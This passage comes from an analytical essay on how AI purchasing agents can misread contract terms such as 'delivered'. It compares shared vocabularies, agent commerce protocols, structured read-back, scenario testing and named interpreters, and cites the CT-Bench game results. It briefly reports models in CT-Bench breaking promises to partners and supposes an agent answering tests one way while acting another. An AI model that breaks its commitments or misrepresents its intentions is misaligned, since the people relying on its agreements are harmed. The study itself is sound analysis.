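For everyday purchases this argument is probably right. It is hard to confirm with figures, because refunds and unanswered complaints leave no court records, while the rare expensive disputes do. ContractSim does not test it, because its agents could not talk or renegotiate after signing. But the argument assumes that someone notices the problem in time and that a remedy is available. In *Quoine*, the programs had finished trading before anyone intervened, and the two sides then spent years in court. A refund also does not give a buyer the cameras it needed for an event on Saturday.

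Automation affects both sides of this calculation. Agents make it cheaper to ask questions, but one agent may repeat the same catalogue error in thousands of deals. If a wrong heading leads 5,000 customers to return an item, and each return costs the seller 10 euros, the seller loses 50,000 euros, although no single customer has a dispute worth pursuing. The seller's agent also needs permission to issue refunds, because an agent that can only accept orders and chase unpaid bills will answer a buyer's complaint with another demand for payment.

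## Fixing the meaning of terms before agreement

A question or a refund can limit the damage once a parcel is late. The camera firms could also avoid the argument by agreeing on what "delivered" means before their agents sign anything.

### One vocabulary for every agent

The most direct way to settle meanings is for all agents to use one vocabulary. Standards already let computers of every make connect to the internet and read each other's files. Developers first approached the problem of meaning through standards too, according to *Developing Semantically Interoperable E-Commerce Systems* (van Diggelen and Dignum, 2007).

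A shared vocabulary reduces the number of translations firms need. If n firms each keep their own vocabulary, they need n(n − 1)/2 translations, one for every pair, so a hundred firms need 4,950. If each firm translates only between its own vocabulary and a common one, a hundred translations are enough. But every message is then translated twice. If each translation is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, both are right only about 90% of the time. Firms could avoid translation altogether by using the common vocabulary internally too.

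Van Diggelen and Dignum object that a standard ontology makes each agent give up a view of the world suited to its task. A camera shop might sort its stock by what customers look for, a repair firm by which parts fit which model, and a carrier by size and weight. A standard that served all three would give each of them many concepts it never uses. Cyc, a project to build an all-purpose ontology, had more than 250,000 terms at the time and would still have needed the product names of every company in the world. An agent's plans and goals also depend on its ontology, so a firm that replaced the ontology would have to change much of the agent's program too.

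They propose that agents share as many standard concepts as possible, reason with their own ontologies, and use other agents' terms only in messages. This answers the objection, but the agents then have to translate again, which can introduce errors.

The objection is stronger for some terms than for others. The shop, the repair firm and the carrier lose almost nothing by using the same codes for euros and kilograms, but they would lose a lot by sorting products the same way.

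### What current protocols leave open

The agent protocols that firms now use mostly follow this division. They fix the meaning of units, signatures and message types, and leave the parties to describe the goods.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the data types in the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, lists eight task states, including "working", "completed" and "rejected". "Completed" means that the task has finished successfully, but the reference does not define success for any particular task. A seller's agent could therefore report a delivery as completed when the carrier collects the parcel. Descriptions of an agent's skills are free text, and a message can contain text, files or any structured data. Agents can require their partners to use an extension with stricter rules, which could define delivery for the firms that adopt it. The A2A specification also lets agents work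 together without revealing their plans or internal reasoning, so neither agent can look up how the other interprets a term.

**NLIP**, Ecma's protocol, standardises only the envelope and leaves each agent to interpret the content, so it does not define a common meaning for terms such as "camera" or "delivered".

The **Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)** secures payments that agents make on behalf of people. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant signs the contents of a checkout, and the user either approves that exact checkout or signs a set of constraints in advance. Anyone who adds a type of constraint must specify its name, data format and evaluation algorithm. The check must run in deterministic code, so two parties that run the same algorithm on the same checkout will get the same answer.

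AP2 leaves the contents of the checkout open. In a dispute, the signed records are evidence of what each party saw, but AP2 does not specify how to resolve it. If two firms disagree about what "delivered by Friday" means, their signatures prove only that both accepted those words.

An earlier version, AP2 v0.1, combines fixed fields with free text. In its example, a shopper's request has fixed fields for whether the purchase must be refundable and when the request expires, and a text field containing "some cool red shoes in my size". The example cart contains one item, "Cool Shoes Max" for 120 dollars, with no field for colour or size. A program can check the expiry date, but someone has to judge whether the shoes fit the description "cool".

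**Agentic Commerce Protocol.** Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a standard that Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created for agents that buy from businesses. According to Stripe, an agent must send a list of items to open a checkout, and it can add the buyer's details and a delivery address. These fields fix where each piece of information goes, but they don't determine whether an item the seller lists as a camera meets the buyer's definition of one.

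Google, Shopify, Amazon, Walmart and other companies developed the **Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP)**, a standard for shopping agents. Under UCP, the business compares its list of supported features with the agent's before a sale and picks the latest version of each feature that both support. This prevents the business and the agent from using different versions of the same feature.

UCP's rules on quantities are the strictest in these protocols. Its *Checkout Capability* gives the example of a supplier that sells loose fasteners by the kilogram. An agent with outdated information orders 2.75 pounds, using the standard code for pounds. The supplier may convert this to 1.25 kilograms with a visible warning, or reject the change and name the correct unit. Neither side may silently reinterpret the other's number. If the agent leaves out the unit, the business applies its own and includes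 it in the reply so that the agent can check it. These rules would catch many of the unit errors that translation programs make.

Delivery has no comparable rule. UCP defines the type of a delivery event as an open text field, where businesses can enter any value that makes sense to them, and gives "shipped" and "delivered" only as common examples. The field was already open in the first release, UCP (2026). A seller that takes "delivered" to mean handed to the carrier can therefore send that value as soon as the carrier has the parcel and still follow the standard.

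Large platforms can add their own rules. Google's *Order lifecycle (post-purchase)* requires businesses that connect to its service to send certain order updates, and specifies what triggers them. For example, a business must report a new order immediately after confirming it. A platform could similarly set one definition of "delivered" for every business that sells through it, but a firm selling through two platforms might then have to use two definitions.

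Leaving such fields open is reasonable because their meaning varies between businesses. A furniture shop may count a sofa as delivered only when it is inside the customer's home, while a software company delivers by sending a licence key. A single definition for both would face van Diggelen and Dignum's objection. But when the fields are left open, two agents can follow a protocol perfectly and still have the mismatch that started the camera firms' argument.

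### Structured read-back

Agents can define the open terms for a single deal with a procedure called structured read-back:

1. The agents negotiate in whatever words they like.
2. A program restates the deal as a record with fixed fields.
3. Each agent reads the record and accepts or rejects it.
4. The deal binds them only if both accept.

The effect depends on what the record adds. Suppose the camera firms have agreed on "delivered by Friday":

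| Field | A record that copies the words | A record that spells them out |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | 20 digital cameras | 20 items from a list of model numbers, new |
| Delivery event | delivered | the carrier scans the parcel at the buyer's warehouse |
| Deadline | Friday | 9 October 2026, 17:00 Paris time |

Both agents would accept the first record, and their mismatch would remain. The second makes them choose between handover and receipt, so a seller that meant handover can object. Read-back therefore works best when the program restates the deal in different and more specific words, which requires someone to know which details to ask about. The program also must not decide such points itself. If it picks receipt without pointing out the choice, a careless seller's agent may accept a term that its owner never intended.

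AP2 has a similar step between a user and their own agent. The agent drafts the authorisation, and a trusted screen shows it to the user for approval. AP2 does not allow software that relies on a language model to run this screen, which reduces the risk that the user sees a different deal from the one the agent submits.

### CT-Bench

Wyse and colleagues used CT-Bench, a board game published in July 2026, to compare contracts that go through a read-back with agreements that stay in English. Two players move across 16 squares, and each move uses up one chip of the square's colour. One player has red chips and the other has blue ones, so each may need the other's chips for some squares. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for every chip it has left, and a player that doesn't gets nothing.

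Without a contract, a player can promise to pay for its partner's move and then refuse. With a structured contract, the game makes each agreed payment automatically. With an English contract, it does so only if a judge model finds that the agreement covers the move. In a fourth version, the players use a structured contract to share points instead of paying for squares. Six models played all 80 boards in each version, against copies of themselves:

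| Contract | Share of the best possible joint score | Games in which both players finished | Negotiations that produced a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 60% | |
| Structured, for points | 78% | 62% | 92% |
| Structured, for squares | 89% | 79% | 80% |
| English, for squares | 75% | 57% | 87% |

The gap was wider on the 20 boards where neither player could finish alone. Both finished in 79% of those games with a structured contract for squares, 61% with no contract and only 46% with an English one. The effect of an English contract varied by model. Across all its games, Llama 4 Maverick finished with its partner 95% of the time without a contract and 62% with an English one, while Qwen-3-30B improved slightly, from 26% to 29%.

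Wyse and colleagues conclude that the English contracts made the players rely too heavily on what they had already agreed, and they do not blame ambiguity for these results. On the boards where the players depended on each other, both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 squares per game, but the players needed four, so they had to arrange the rest during the game. Players with an English contract proposed 1.4 such trades per game, compared with 3.0 for players with a structured one. When a player declined to trade, it cited its contract as the reason 94% of the time with English contracts and 74% of the time with structured ones.

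Misreading is still possible under this explanation. A player that refuses a trade it needs because "we have a contract" has overestimated what the contract provides. It may have planned badly or misunderstood which squares the agreement covered, and the study does not separate these causes.

Of 1,155 moves that the judge approved under English contracts, only three (0.26%) were outside the agreement. In each case the judge had confused a square with one nearby. The researchers did not check moves that the judge refused, and a wrongful refusal could stop a player from finishing. Such refusals were probably uncommon, because players made about as many moves under English contracts as under structured ones.

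The last column of the table shows that fewer negotiations produced a contract when both players had to approve a record at the end, although players negotiated over squares in the same way for both kinds of contract. The difference was larger in a version of the game with ordinary trading, where 73% of negotiations produced a contract with the approval step, compared with 89% without it. Some players may have rejected a record that misstated the deal, as a read-back is meant to let them do. Others may have used the extra step to back out. The published results do not show how often each happened.

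Wyse and colleagues also ran 320 games in which GPT-4.1 played with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Qwen-3-30B, on boards where the players depended on each other. Their scores imply these shares of the best possible joint score:

| Players | No contract | English contract | Structured contract for squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of GPT-4.1 | 87% | 67% | 91% |
| Two copies of Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 56% | 93% |
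| Two copies of Qwen-3-30B | 8% | 61% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 61% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B | 22% | 44% | 77% |

If models from different developers often misunderstood each other's English, mixed pairs would do worse with English contracts than two copies of the same model. GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5 did not, since their 61% is between the results for two copies of each. GPT-4.1 and Qwen-3-30B did worse together than either did with a copy of itself. But this is weak evidence of misunderstanding, because Qwen-3-30B also often broke its promises when there was no contract. Haiku 4.5 kept all its promises to GPT-4.1, and that pair did best with no contract.

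CT-Bench is a good test of whether binding records help agents that might otherwise cheat, but it tests mismatch poorly because its terms are colours and coordinates on a board that both players can see. These leave much less room for interpretation than words like "delivered" or "refurbished".

### Comparing answers to test cases

A read-back depends on someone noticing that "delivered" needs a definition. Two agents can look for differences they haven't noticed by classifying the same list of scenarios before signing. Each agent marks a scenario, such as "the carrier collects the parcel on Thursday and brings it on Monday", as keeping or breaking the promise, and they discuss any on which their answers differ. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* used a version of this idea in its simulation, which certified only terms on which agents rarely contradicted each other.

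Suppose the agents differ on a share d of all scenarios and the tests are an independent random sample of them. The chance that n tests miss every difference is

(1 − d)ⁿ

If d is 5%, 58 tests miss every difference about 5% of the time. Rarer differences need many more tests:

| Share of scenarios on which the agents differ | Tests needed to find a difference at least 95% of the time |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
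| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of tests needed is roughly three divided by d, so large differences take few tests to find. Pairs of models in the insurance benchmark disagreed about a third of the time, so eight random tests would usually have exposed a difference. But if two agents differ on 1% of scenarios, 58 tests will miss the difference more often than not.

Because language models sometimes contradict themselves, the agents should repeat any scenario on which they differ before they treat it as a mismatch.

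The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble future deals. Past orders are a reasonable source of scenarios for a firm that sells the same cameras every week, but they contain few examples of strikes, recalls or new products. A person writing scenarios can include only events they have thought of. In the Singapore cryptocurrency case, a forgotten password update led to sales at 250 times the market price, which a test writer would be very unlikely to anticipate. A language model could write more scenarios, but it may miss the same cases as the agents being tested.

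Deliberately chosen scenarios can be more efficient than random ones. If the carrier is late 1% of the time, a random sample needs about 300 parcels for a good chance of including a late one, while a person who suspects a problem can ask about a late parcel directly. Each firm could contribute the scenarios that would cost it most if the other side disagreed. But agreement on chosen scenarios doesn't give a precise estimate of how often the firms would disagree on the rest, so it makes sense to use some of each.

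An agent might also answer the tests one way and act another. The firms can discourage this by attaching the scenarios and answers to the contract as binding examples. A seller that classified a Monday arrival as late then can't easily claim later that it always meant handover.

### Naming an interpreter in advance

No list of scenarios covers every case, so the firms might agree on who will interpret the terms in the cases it leaves out. The interpreter could be an arbitrator, a trade association or a particular language model. Without one, a court would have to decide under its default rules, which is slow and expensive for a dispute over a parcel of cameras.

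Van Diggelen and Dignum discuss a related idea, an "ontology agent" that other agents consult when they need a translation. They point out that this only moves the problem, because the ontology agent still has to find the right correspondences and the others have to trust it. The same is true of an interpreter, which replaces two answers with one that may be bad.

Having one answer is still useful, because if both firms know before signing that a certain arbitrator counts only receipt as delivery, the seller can charge for a faster carrier or refuse the deal. If they consult the arbitrator only after a parcel is late, they will already have signed a false agreement, and the result will surprise one of them.

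A language model makes it easy to ask early and often. The contract would have to specify the model version, its instructions, the wording of the question and how many times to ask, since changing any of these can change the verdict. It would also need to name a replacement in case the developer withdraws the model. Because both firms know in advance which model will judge them, either might draft terms that look harmless to the other but that the model would interpret in the drafter's favour.

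UCP avoids most of this for quantities by making the business's answer authoritative. This is quick and adds no overhead, but it lets one party decide what the terms mean. That is acceptable for units, because the buyer's agent sees the answer before it pays and can leave. It would be much less acceptable for deciding after payment whether a parcel had arrived.

### Who decides when "delivered" becomes true

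A contract in code might release the buyer's payment as soon as a field called "delivered" becomes true. This arguably only moves the problem, because some person or program still has to set that field. CT-Bench avoids this because the game itself records each player's position, but a contract for cameras needs a report from the outside world.

The firms could define delivery as a scan by the carrier at the buyer's address. They could still disagree about whether a parcel counts as delivered if the driver scans it in the van, leaves it with a neighbour or delivers an empty box. UCP's sample order has an event with the type "delivered" and the description "Delivered to front door", which would do little to settle a dispute over a parcel stolen from the doorstep.

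The objection is correct, but moving the problem can make it smaller. The question "Was it delivered?" may have no definite answer, but both firms can look up whether the carrier's system recorded a scan at this address before 17:00 on Friday. Using the scan as the test replaces a disagreement about meaning with a possible disagreement about facts, which a photograph or a location record can often settle.

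A precise term can also fail to capture what the parties wanted. The buyer wants working cameras, but a scan of an empty box would satisfy the contract. A looser term such as "received in good order" would rule out the empty box but leave more room for argument. Wyse and colleagues note a similar weakness in their structured contracts, which may do less well where the parties cannot foresee every outcome. The camera firms could use the scan to release payment automatically and let an interpreter reverse the payment in unusual cases. When they name the interpreter, they would then need to agree only on what counts as unusual, though they could misread that term too.

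### What each remedy costs and catches

| Remedy | Main cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Writing and maintaining the standard, and a poorer fit to each firm's task | Different names, units and currencies | Different readings of the same standard term |
| Structured read-back | One more step in each deal, and some deals that fall through | Omissions, errors in recording the deal, and choices that the record spells out | Vague words that the record copies |
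| Test cases | Writing the scenarios and collecting two sets of answers | Common differences, even if nobody suspected them | Rare and unforeseen cases |
| Named interpreter | A fee, and dependence on the interpreter's judgement | Any difference that the firms ask about before signing | False agreements that nobody asks about, though it can settle the resulting disputes |

How much a firm should spend on testing terms depends on how often a difference in meaning matters and how much a dispute costs. Suppose the camera firms expect to make 50 deals, each dispute costs them 20 euros in total, and each answer from an agent costs one cent. If their readings of "delivered" give different results in 30% of deals, they can expect 15 disputes costing 300 euros. Nine random tests, each answered by both agents, would cost 18 cents and probably reveal the problem.

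If their readings differ in only one deal in a thousand, the expected loss is 1 euro, and the 2,995 tests needed to find the difference would cost about 60 euros. The firms would do better to skip the tests and pay for the occasional dispute. But if a single dispute could cost 50,000 euros, the expected loss would be 2,500 euros and the tests would be worth buying, as long as the scenarios included the kind of case that causes the dispute.
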